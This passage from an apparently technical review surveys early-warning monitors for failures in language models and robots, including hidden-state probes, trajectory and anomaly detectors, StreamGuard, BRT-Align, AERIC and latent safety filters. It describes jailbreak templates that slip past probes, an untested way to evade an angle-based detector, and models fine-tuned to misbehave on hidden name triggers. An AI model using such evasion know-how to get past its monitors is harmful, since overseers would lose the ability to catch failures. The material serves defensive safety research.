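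*Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (Akrout and Wilson, 2026) provides the best argument for looking at the moves between states as well as the states themselves. Its first theoretical result is that two processes can visit nearly the same states while moving between them differently. For example, a point circling clockwise covers the same ground as one circling anticlockwise. A classifier cannot distinguish the two from a single snapshot, or from many snapshots if it ignores their order, but it can from two successive positions.

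The second result is that the competing-models method's error rate falls exponentially with the length of the response. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% would therefore take about twice as many tokens. The proof assumes that each response follows one of two stable linear systems throughout, with independent, normally distributed noise, and that the two systems move differently. An early warning is meant to catch responses that start out true and turn false halfway, but these violate the first assumption.

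Neither experiment shows that the moves between states matter more than the states themselves. A model fitted to unsafe text will predict badly in regions where unsafe text is rare, so ΔE can also pick up differences in topic. The obvious control is a plain probe on the average of the same embeddings, but the published comparisons are with language models acting as judges, methods that sample several answers, and fine-tuned guards.

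### Hidden Markov models of the prompt

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, makes a similar comparison with the network's own hidden states. Doda starts with a probe that reads the last token of a prompt and classifies the request as harmful or not. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probe caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests. When Doda wrapped the same kind of requests in jailbreak templates, such as role play, the probe missed between 13% and 36% of them.

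The evidence was often present earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapper for 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. The same probe detected all of these jailbreaks when applied to the request's tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average peak score on those tokens was 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged every jailbreak, but also every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. This method, called max-pooling, worked for Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who trained their probes to work with pooled features. Doda's probe was trained only on last tokens, and its scores on other tokens were unreliable.

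A hidden Markov model uses the whole sequence instead. Here each of its unseen states has its own cloud of likely hidden-state vectors, and fixed probabilities govern the switches between them. It is simpler than the switching model of Carson and Reisizadeh, because a regime says where the vectors lie and has no rule for how they move. Doda reduced the vectors to 64 numbers and fitted one two-state model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones. The score is

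s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(trajectory) − log p_harmless(trajectory)]

where T is the number of tokens. Dividing by T stops long prompts from getting extreme scores merely because they are long.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught by the probe | Jailbreaks caught by the trajectory model | False alarms of the probe on XSTest | False alarms of the trajectory model on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
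| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The improvement is large in both relevant columns, and Doda set the threshold using only plainly worded prompts, not jailbreaks. But the test contains no harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, so the trajectory model's scores may reflect the template instead of the request. They may also reflect prompt length, since longer XSTest prompts tended to score higher (rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48) and a template makes a prompt longer. Doda also didn't shuffle the tokens to test whether their order contributes anything, as Harrasse and colleagues did with sentences.

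Doda presents the method as a diagnostic, not a finished defence. It gives an early warning because it runs before the model writes its reply, but it detects harmful requests and doesn't predict whether the model will comply.

### Detectors that see only normal examples

The trajectory model and the competing linear models both need examples of the bad class. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, does without them by asking whether a single state is unusual. The detector takes the hidden states at the last token of 200 harmless prompts and finds c, the direction along which they vary most. For a new prompt with hidden state h, it computes the angle

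θ = arccos( h · c / ‖h‖ )

and scores how improbable that angle is under a bell curve fitted to the harmless prompts. Angles that are too large and too small count equally. This turned out to be necessary. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, harmless prompts averaged 1.18 radians with a spread of 0.27, and harmful ones averaged 1.80, about 2.3 spreads above. In the corresponding version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, harmful prompts were about 2.4 spreads *below* the harmless average.

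The method separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964 on six versions of these two small models. The AUROC barely changed in versions whose ability to refuse had been removed, which suggests that the signal is separate from refusal. This is the method's main advantage over a probe that may have learned to predict refusals, besides needing no harmful training data.

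At a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful prompts, the reported precision implies false alarms on about 7% to 13% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, nearly every alarm would be false. The harmful prompts' angles were also suspiciously similar, with a spread of only 0.03 to 0.05 radians. Llorente-Saguer thinks this is most likely because the prompts share a sentence template, so the detector may be detecting the template rather than harm. The layer was also chosen using the harmful test prompts, although every layer had an AUROC above 0.88. Nobody has yet tried to evade the detector by writing harmful prompts with an ordinary angle, which would be the obvious attack.

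Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gave this approach a harder test by building the failure into the model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names they had not seen. This resembles the position of a supervisor who can check a model's easy work and wants to know whether it behaves the same way on work too hard to check.

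The simplest detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between the new hidden state and the average trusted one. Its mean AUROC was 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, but scores varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.89 to 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic and 0.42 to 0.53 on the five other tasks. Fine-tuning had failed on some of these other tasks, so there was no faulty behaviour to detect. But Llama did learn the faulty rules for city populations and text sentiment, and the detectors still averaged 0.49 and 0.53.

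Johnston and colleagues tried many alternatives, including features based on how much each part of the network influences the answer. No detector worked on every task and model. Most detectors that used hidden states succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between some of them, so a second detector of this type would rarely catch what the first missed.

Two findings suggest that the detectors partly recognised the context rather than the error. Most results got worse when the researchers went from a single pair of names to 32 names, so the earlier detectors had probably been relying on the name. The Mahalanobis detector also did about as well when the faulty rule gave the correct answer. Such a detector could still help someone who wants to know which rule a model is following, but as a leak alarm it would stop runs that were about to end well.

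Unlike a probe, such a detector could in principle catch a kind of failure the first time it happens. But without examples of that failure, an operator can't measure whether the detector would score 1.0 or 0.5 on it.

### Slowing down before a tipping point

Researchers who study climate and ecosystems look for a different sign, called critical slowing down. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and each value resembles the previous one more closely. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) applies the two usual measurements, variance and lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between values one step apart), to a time series. In Hong's scalar example, where each value is a fixed multiple of the last plus noise, the autocorrelation equals that multiple, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9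 increases the variance from 1.3 to 5.3. A monitor could track both quantities without knowing what lies beyond the tipping point. But *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems in which both fall before a transition. In the magnet simulations in *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022), trained classifiers gave better warnings than these indicators at every lead time tested.

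Apparently nobody has tested this on a network's hidden states as a warning of failure. The nearest study, *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024), looked at the output instead. It tracked how often a model wrote a proper noun at each position in the text, and found that this frequency took longest to settle at intermediate temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). This slowing occurred near a transition that depends on the temperature setting, and no run was heading for a failure. Within a run, the sign could appear only if the model approached the failure gradually. It would not precede the abrupt forks that Jaca and colleagues saw after a single differing token, or a failure caused by a malicious instruction in a tool's answer. An agent that finishes in ten turns also provides only ten points if measured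 once per turn, too few to measure a trend in variance with any confidence.

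## Predicting the failure instead of the state

An operator can estimate the probability that the customer-records agent will leak, given the run so far, in three ways. Sampling lets the network continue copies of the run many times with fresh random draws, then counts the leaks. State forecasting uses a latent dynamics model to predict later hidden states and a classifier to detect leaks from them. Direct prediction applies a probe, trained on runs with known outcomes, to the current hidden state. The third premise, that forecasting the state adds something, therefore depends on whether state forecasting estimates this probability more accurately than the other two methods, or equally well with fewer resources.

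### What sampling costs

Sampling needs no training, and because the network itself writes each continuation, there is no dynamics model whose errors could build up. The trouble is the number of continuations. If a failure has probability p, at least one of n samples contains it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure has a 1% chance of occurring, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then the estimate is rough, since three failures in 300 samples are compatible with a true risk of anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. An operator who took 300 samples every 100 tokens would generate 1.65 million tokens to monitor a 1,000-token reply. For an agent, each sample also needs a simulated environment, so that trial runs don't send real emails.

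*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with far rarer failures, outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which plain sampling is infeasible. One method in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Another method splits each final-layer hidden state into the part that favours the rare token and the rest, then combines parts from different samples, so that 1,000 samples yield a million artificial states. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent, but the method's preprocessing only makes them uncorrelated, so the estimate can be biased. Both methods measure how often random inputs produce an output, which is useful for testing a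 model before release but doesn't give the risk of one particular run.

### The information argument

Call the states so far X, the forecast g(X) and the classifier c. The alarm score is c(g(X)), which is itself a function of X. A direct predictor can be any function of X, including this one, so the best direct predictor is at least as good as the best forecast-based one. Information theory has a general version, called the data processing inequality:

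I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here Y is whether the run fails, and I measures how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another.

The forecast can easily be a worse guide to failure than the current state. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be holding raw records, which lead to a leak 60% of the time, or a summary, which leads to one 2% of the time. If the forecast for both is "about to write an email", a classifier that sees only the forecast has to give both a risk of 31%, while a probe on the current state can give the records 60% and the summary 2%.

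Adding randomness doesn't overcome this limit, because the random draws in a simulated future are independent of the ones the software will make in the real run. With enough samples, the estimated risk approaches the true risk, but sampling can't predict whether this particular run will fail. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) argues further that a probe on the hidden states can't beat the best possible predictor that reads the text, because the network computes those states from the text. That predictor might, however, need a copy of the network to do as well as the probe.

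Direct prediction can also need little memory. According to *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, the memory needed for a simple random source with two hidden states grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so each tenfold gain in accuracy requires about the same number of extra bits.

### Where a forecast could still help

The information argument is about the best possible predictor, but real probes are small and learn from limited data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages that in theory contain the opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting them creates information that the reader can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this doesn't violate the inequality, because processing the data only makes the information in it easier to use. A dynamics model might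 help a linear probe in the same way, by turning a complicated pattern in the current state into a simple one in the forecast state. Adding a layer to the probe might also work, and would take less compute.

A stronger reason to forecast states is that failure labels are scarce. If 20 of 1,000 recorded runs end in a leak, a linear probe on a state of 4,096 numbers has to fit 4,097 weights from 20 positive examples. If each run has 30 sentences, a dynamics model can learn from 29,000 transitions between sentences without any failure labels. It would still need a classifier for the forecast states, but labels for the present, such as "this email contains raw records", are easier to collect than labels for what a state will lead to. But an operator could also use the unlabelled runs to learn a compact description of the states, then train a direct probe on that description. This would provide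 the benefit of the unlabelled data without requiring a forecast during the run.

Definitions of failure also change. Suppose the company decides that the agent must not email supplier prices either. A direct predictor of leaks would need retraining on the outcomes of past runs. With state forecasting, the company could keep the dynamics model and change only the classifier. This is an advantage over direct prediction, but stored continuations from sampling share it because a new judge can rescore them.

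Finally, a forecast can compare actions the agent has not yet taken. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) combines the two approaches in a text game. One model predicts the next state of the game after each of four candidate actions, and a second model estimates the chance of eventual success from each predicted state. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Rollout error has little chance to build up because the forecast covers only one step and direct prediction covers the rest. The predicted states are text descriptions rather than hidden states.

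Nobody seems to have measured any of these advantages for hidden states. A fair test would compare a direct probe with a forecast-based monitor on the same states and training runs, reduce the number of labelled failures step by step, and record at what point, if any, the monitor outperforms the probe.

### Learning from sampled continuations

An operator can also do the sampling once, before release, and train a direct predictor on the results. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues did this in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) with StreamGuard, a guard model that reads only the text of a reply. For each partial reply in the training data, four other language models wrote four continuations each, and an existing guard model scored every completed reply for harm from 0 to 1. The training target is the average of the 16 scores. The partial reply "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions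 yet, but most of its continuations do, so it gets a high target.

The simpler approach is to give every partial reply the label of the complete one. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks harmless openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever the reply turns out badly. But Subhnil and colleagues prove that a predictor trained on final labels also learns the expected outcome, given enough data, because the labels of similar states average out. Sampling several continuations of each partial reply mainly reduces noise. If the true risk is 25%, a single label has a standard deviation of 0.43 and an average of 16 labels has one of 0.11. The noise remains a problem for rare failures, because with a risk of 1%, all 16 continuations are harmless 85% of the time.

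The largest StreamGuard, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe replies on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard of the same size trained to detect the point where a reply has already become unsafe, flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of a set of harmless replies that resemble harmful ones.

"On time" here means before the end of the unsafe sentence, which is a generous standard. The unsafe sentence is the first one in 91% of the replies, so a guard that recognised dangerous prompts and fired at once would do very well. The comparison also doesn't establish that learning from continuations caused the improvement, because the two guards started from different base models and the ablations don't include a StreamGuard trained on final labels.

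In the ablations, training on the maximum harm across continuations instead of the average raised the on-time rate from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms on the harmless replies from 4.5% to 6.8%. The two targets can differ widely. If one continuation in 16 is harmful, the average is about 0.06 and the maximum is 1.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) used the same approach to predict how often a reasoning model would repeat its answer. They ran the model ten times on each training prompt, then trained a copy of it to estimate this rate from one finished run. The copy predicted the rate better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did when given the same run, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. Training only a small prediction head on the model's existing states gave worse results, so a small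 probe may not be enough for this kind of forecast. Because the copy's input includes the final answer, it can't be used to warn of a failure before that run ends.

Subhnil and colleagues got weaker results in mathematics. They sampled continuations at regular points in wrong solutions by two Qwen3 models to find whether and where each solution became impossible to rescue. A probe trained on final labels predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, only slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier that used eleven features of the text. On the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the wrong solutions in which a single step had ruined a good start, compared with 47% of those that another continuation could still have rescued until the end. An alarm would be most useful in the first group, because a warning before that step could save the answer.

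A new probe that also learned from the sampled success rates of wrong solutions tended to rate rescuable solutions as more likely to be right than ruined ones, reversing the first probe's ranking. On the larger model, the new probe rated the ruined solution higher in 40% of pairs, compared with 76% for the first probe. The two probes also differed in design, so the training labels may not explain the whole change.

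The sampled rates helped less in locating the fatal step. A related probe's estimates for individual steps were on average further from the sampled rates than a constant guess of zero, and no single probe located the fatal step better than a rule based only on the solution's length. A search that used the sampled continuations found the step, to within two steps, in 80.4% of cases. But the same samples had defined the right answer, so this figure reflects the search's efficiency more than its accuracy. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the probes do detect some information about the fatal step, but that labels based on 4 to 16 samples are too noisy for it to improve the score.

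### Value functions and backward reachability

StreamGuard learns a value function, which gives for each state an outcome that is still to come, in this case the average harm. Control engineers often use the worst moment still to come instead. They start from a safety margin ℓ(z), which is positive when state z is safe and zero or negative when it is a failure. The states with ℓ(z) ≤ 0 form the failure set. The value of a state is the lowest margin from that moment until the end:

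V(z_t) = min( ℓ(z_t), V(z_(t+1)) )

At the last state, V equals ℓ. If V(z_t) is zero or negative, the run is in the failure set now or will enter it later. The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, which is found by working backwards from the failures. In robotics, the definition usually also assumes that the robot takes the best available action at each step, as in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), so the unsafe states are those from which no action can prevent failure.

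In a five-token reply with margins 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, the fourth token is a failure, and the reply then recovers.

| Token | Safety margin | Lowest margin still to come | Label taken from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The running minimum, computed backwards, is 0.1 at token 5 and −0.1 at tokens 1 to 4. It therefore flags the first four states, three of which come before the failure. Labels taken only from the end of the reply flag none, because the reply ends safely.

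### BRT-Align

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Its method is called BRT-Align, after the backward reachable tube. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A small network learns to predict the value from the latest token's hidden state at layer 20. One version learns from the running minimum and the other from the margin at the end of the reply.

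The BRT-Align paper describes the language model as a dynamical system, but its method has no latent dynamics model. The next states in the recursion come from recorded replies, and during a run the small network maps the current state directly to a score. The method is therefore a direct predictor, and the version with end labels is close to an ordinary probe.

The running minimum also fades with distance. To make training stable, Karnik and Bansal use

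V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min( ℓ(z_t), V(z_(t+1)) )

with γ = 0.99. Each step back mixes in 1% of the current margin, which is usually safe. In the five-token example, the value at token 1 becomes −0.088. If a longer reply had a margin of 0.4 at every token before a failure of −0.1, the value would turn positive 23 tokens before the failure, so even a perfectly trained network would give at most 22 tokens of warning.

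On Llama2-7b, the version with the running minimum correctly classified 98.5% of unsafe replies and 75.0% of safe ones, while the version with end labels scored 96.0% and 84.0%. Neither of the two rival methods was competitive, since one flagged almost every reply and the other almost none. Karnik and Bansal attribute the difference between the two versions to the minimum, which passes the worst risk backwards. But lowering the threshold on the end-label version would also catch more unsafe replies and flag more safe ones, so it is unclear whether the running minimum improved the ranking of replies or only made the monitor more cautious.

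A false-alarm rate of 25% produces many false alarms when most replies are safe. In BeaverTails, one of the test sets, 14.1% of Llama2-7b's replies count as unsafe. At the reported rates, 1,000 of the model's replies on this test set would produce about 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones.

Some of these false alarms may be correct warnings, because the test labels a reply safe or unsafe based on the margin at its end. It would label the five-token reply above safe and count a warning about its fourth token as a false alarm.

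The tweet classifier also limits what the results mean. It recognises offensive language, so a polite email with customer records attached would have a margin close to the maximum. On a set of jailbreak prompts written as harmful instructions, it counted only 4% of Llama2-7b's replies as unsafe, which may be because the model rarely complied or because it complied politely.

Karnik and Bansal also use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Each state in a run then has only one future, so its worst future is the one that happens. With ordinary sampling, a state has many possible futures, and almost any state has some very unlikely continuation that is offensive. Scoring each state by its worst possible future would therefore flag nearly all of them. The value function would have to use an average, as StreamGuard does, or ignore futures below some probability.

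### The claim of seven to ten tokens

According to Karnik and Bansal, the version with the running minimum anticipates harmful replies 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. The table they cite lists the position of the first flagged token, counted from the start of the reply, which averages between 7.4 and 12.3 on the five models. The table doesn't include the position of the harmful text, so the lead time can't be calculated from it. An alarm at token 8 would be 52 tokens early if the harmful text came at token 60, but three tokens late if it came at token 5.

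In the same table, the running minimum raises its first alarm 2.6 to 16.6 tokens sooner than the end labels do, but a more cautious monitor would also raise alarms sooner. To support the claim, Karnik and Bansal would have to mark where the offensive text begins and measure how far ahead of that point the alarm comes, as De Negri and colleagues do for other failures.

Their examples show that early alarms do occur. In one, a footballer in a restaurant meets a stranger who eventually insults him, and the monitor reacts before the insult. But in another, the prompt stops halfway through a swear word and the model's first token completes it, so a warning during the reply can't come before the failure.

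### AERIC

*AERIC* builds the distance to the harm into its training labels. These come from FineHarm, a dataset introduced in *From Judgment to Interference*, whose annotations show where the harmful part of a reply begins. If that is token o, the label at token t is 1 when

0 ≤ o − t ≤ 16

and 0 otherwise. With an onset at token 40, the positive labels run from token 24 to token 40. A linear probe trained on these labels estimates whether harm is about to start, without predicting any later hidden state.

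The monitor combines this hazard score with two others. A support score detects careful, calming replies and lowers the total, so that a conversation about suicide doesn't set off an alarm just because it is intense. A residual score, trained on safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts, compares the current state with a summary of the prompt. Each probe reads a version of the hidden state compressed to 128 numbers, so the three have only 387 trained weights in total. The monitor then smooths the total by adding 30% of the new score to 70% of the previous smoothed one, which adds a few tokens of delay.

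With Qwen3-8B, the full monitor reached an AUROC of 0.714 on a set of unsafe dialogues and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice, compared with 0.683 and 0.822 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. The monitor slowed generation by 2.3%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream slowed it by 79%. But the hazard score alone reached only 0.684 on the dialogues and 0.687 on the harmful advice. The support score, which detects a kind of reply and makes no forecast, accounted for most of the gain on harmful advice.

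This puts the hazard score at a slight disadvantage, because the AUROC uses the smoothed score at the end of the finished reply. By then the harm has usually begun, so the hazard label has, by definition, gone back to 0. For the same reason, these AUROCs are not evidence of early warning.

A second test measured how early AERIC raises an alarm, using a threshold that allowed alarms on at most 10% of safe replies in the calibration data. Qwen3-8B received 320 harmful requests and an instruction not to refuse. AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64.4% of them, and within eight tokens on 57.5%. Alarms that early may be a reaction to the request rather than to harm that is about to start. The test can't show which, because it has no harmless requests and doesn't mark where the harm begins. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 10.6% within 64 tokens, but it used its own threshold, which may allow fewer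 false alarms.

### Steering on a forecast

A value function can also help change the outcome. BRT-Align alters the hidden state only when its predicted value is at or below a threshold α. It tries random changes to the state, up to a maximum size R, and keeps the change that gives the highest predicted value. The model then continues from the altered state.

Karnik and Bansal tested this on prompts that had led to offensive replies. Steering made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the replies safe, compared with 30% to 48%, depending on the model, for the better of the two rival methods. Greedy decoding helps here because it shows exactly what the model would have written without steering. The effect was smaller over all prompts, where the share of safe replies rose from 90.1% to 95.9% on Llama2-7b and from 98.1% to 98.3% on gpt-oss-20b.

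These safety figures come from the same tweet classifier that trained the value function, so steering may have raised the classifier's scores without improving the replies. Karnik and Bansal describe the changes as minimal, but on Qwen2-1.5B they allowed changes of up to 100 in length, which can replace the state altogether, since the longest hidden state at that layer measures 80. The value function was also not trained on such altered states, so its predictions for them are extrapolations. Some of the steered replies are inoffensive because they make little sense, such as one about imagining being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

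Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail called ReGuard, which combines a value function with a fallback policy that takes over when the agent's next action looks unsafe. ReGuard reads text descriptions, and the failures it guards against are events in a simulated world, such as a collision or a shopping cart that exceeds the budget. In a driving task, they compared it with a monitor trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. They paired that monitor with a recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The combination barely improved on having no recovery policy, because by the time the next action would cause a crash, it was usually too late to steer away. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents it guarded.

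This is good evidence for training on later consequences instead of the next step, at least in a simulator that can supply them. But ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It had flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its fallback policy failed to prevent a crash.

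## Predicted latent states in robot failure monitoring

ReGuard learned the later consequences of an action without forecasting any hidden states. Other robot monitors do forecast them, and robotics researchers have gone furthest in building complete systems that turn a state forecast into an alarm. In most of these systems, the latent state summarises camera images rather than the computation inside the robot's control network.

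### Imagined rollouts

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, built a monitor for a robot arm that assembles gears and packs coffee pods. It has four parts:

1. An encoder turns camera images and the arm's own position readings into a latent state.
2. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the recent ones and the next action. It includes a random draw, so repeated predictions differ.
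3. The policy, which is the network that chooses the arm's actions, works on the same latent states. It can therefore choose an action for a predicted state as if the arm were already there. Alternating between the policy and the dynamics model produces an "imagined" rollout.
4. A classifier estimates whether a state is a failure.

The monitor generates 200 rollouts of ten steps each and averages the classifier's results. It requests human help when this average exceeds 0.6 for at least five of the last ten states, or when the predicted states are far from anything in the human demonstrations. Because the monitor classifies each rollout before averaging, a few predicted failures still raise the average. They might not if it averaged the predicted states first and then classified the result.

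The classifier doesn't need examples of real failures because it learns from the moments just before a person takes over. During the first round of work, a person watched the robot and took over whenever something looked wrong. By the third round, the robot and its human helper succeeded in 92.5% of coffee-pod runs and 82.9% of gear runs. With ThriftyDAgger, a rival monitor that estimates risk directly, the figures were 57.5% and 70.0%. But the two monitors also learned from different labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the forecasts helped. Liu, Dass and colleagues attribute most of their monitor's closer match to human judgement to the human takeovers.

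A follow-up, *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), extended the idea to several robots doing different tasks. A world model consists of an encoder and a dynamics model.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger world model, whose image encoder has about a billion parameters and was trained on internet video. It monitors vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. At each decision, the world model predicts the latent state that the planned movements will produce, and a small transformer scores the sequence of predictions so far. On simulated household tasks averaging 8,557 steps, Foresight's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the best version of SAFE, which predicts failure directly from the policy's own hidden states. On the shortest tasks, SAFE was slightly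 ahead, at 0.91 to 0.89. These AUROCs use the highest score anywhere in a run, so an alarm after the failure counts as much as one before it.

### The two routes on the same task

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) provides the best-matched comparison. Its monitor decides whether to stop a robot just before its gripper closes on an object. Half a second before the planned closure, the monitor encodes three camera views into a latent state of 384 numbers. A dynamics model then takes in the planned actions one at a time and predicts the latent state half a second after the closure. A linear probe estimates the risk of a failed grasp from this predicted state. The dynamics model was trained on unlabelled robot recordings, and the probe on roughly 250 labelled grasps per task.

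The table gives the AUROC of three linear probes on the same 50 live attempts per object.

| Object | Current state | Current state and planned actions | Forecast state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.829 | 0.875 | 0.960 |
| Box | 0.843 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Pencil | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.930 |
| Towel | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.904 |

In principle, the probe in the middle column could match the forecast, because it has the same inputs. It nearly did for the box and the towel but not for the cup or the pencil, and replacing it with a larger neural network didn't close the gap. The likely reason is that a direct probe must learn how movements affect the scene from a few hundred labelled grasps, while the dynamics model can learn this from unlabelled data, an advantage one would expect forecasting to have when labels are scarce.

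The evidence is still modest. With about 25 failures and 25 successes per object, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.05. Zheng and colleagues also didn't train the direct probe on features learned from the same unlabelled recordings, which might have helped it as much.

To test whether the forecast responds to the planned action, the researchers replaced the plan of a successful grasp with one from a failed grasp and left the images unchanged. The predicted risk rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the object.

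Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, ran a similar comparison over whole tasks. Their detector scores the current camera images. Their predictor takes the detector's representation of those images and the planned actions, forecasts the representation up to ten steps later, and passes it to the same scoring layer. They measure performance with

score = ½ · (average share of a failed run still left at the alarm + share of successful runs without an alarm)

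where a missed failure counts as zero. A monitor that catches every failure halfway through and raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs scores 0.70. One that never raises an alarm scores 0.50, and so does one that always raises it at the first step.

On four combinations of policy and task set, the predictor beat the detector by only 0.005 to 0.014, which is within the variation between training runs. This is a weak result for forecasting, since only the predictor had the planned actions as input. Raising an alarm when either one fired improved on the better of the two by 0.006 to 0.025. With OpenVLA, one of the policies, the predictor caught 17 of 75 failures that the detector missed, and the detector caught four that the predictor missed. Combining two separately trained detectors would show whether the gain comes from the forecast or just from having a second monitor.

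The most informative experiment varied the predictor's training goal. When trained only to forecast the future representation, the predictor scored 0.493, no better than a monitor that never raises an alarm. It scored 0.642 when trained only to predict the future risk, and 0.683 when trained to do both. In this system, state forecasting helped only when added to direct risk prediction. Looking further ahead didn't help on another policy, where horizons of 1 to 30 steps all scored between 0.736 and 0.755.

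These scores may overstate performance in live use. The best alarm thresholds depended on the fraction of the run completed, which an operator can't know during a run of uncertain length. With thresholds based on elapsed steps instead, the detector's score on OpenVLA fell from 0.671 to 0.535.

### Latent safety filters

A robot's failure can become unavoidable before anything looks wrong. If it yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by the closed end, slowing down a moment later may not prevent a spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces a "latent safety filter" to find such states. The method trains a world model, then a classifier that recognises visible failures from the world model's latent states. It then uses the reachability recursion to learn a value function from futures the world model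 predicts. A negative value marks a state from which even the safest actions lead to failure.

While the filter is running, the world model forecasts only one step, the result of the action the robot is about to take. If the value of that predicted state is too low, a safety policy takes over. Longer rollouts happen during training, so compounding error can distort the value function, but it doesn't build up during the run.

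In one simulated example, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The failure classifier flagged step 28, when the neighbouring blocks had fallen, while the value function flagged step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised safe completions from 64% to 80%. When a real arm handled a bag of Skittles using a policy trained on bad grasps, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. All but one of the remaining spills involved less than 5% of the bag. This result comes from only 15 runs with the filter and 15 without.

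The filter depends on the world model's training data. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car on recordings without any right turns. The filter was then overly cautious, classifying states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

Predicting safety when a failure is coming is more dangerous than the opposite mistake. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without recordings of a car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model was used to predict what would happen as the car drove into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. A check for unusual predicted states like the 2023 monitor's could miss this error because the false prediction looks like an ordinary safe state.

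Their remedy is to measure uncertainty about the transition instead. They train several dynamics models from different starting weights and compute how much their predictions disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each model expects anyway. Call this disagreement u. The safety margin becomes

new margin = min( ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) )

where ℓ(z) is the classifier's margin for state z, ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. If ℓ(z) is 0.4, κ is 1, ε is 0.5 and u is 0.8, the new margin is −0.3, so the filter treats the transition as a failure even though the predicted state looks safe. The value function then steers the robot away from situations that the world model doesn't understand.

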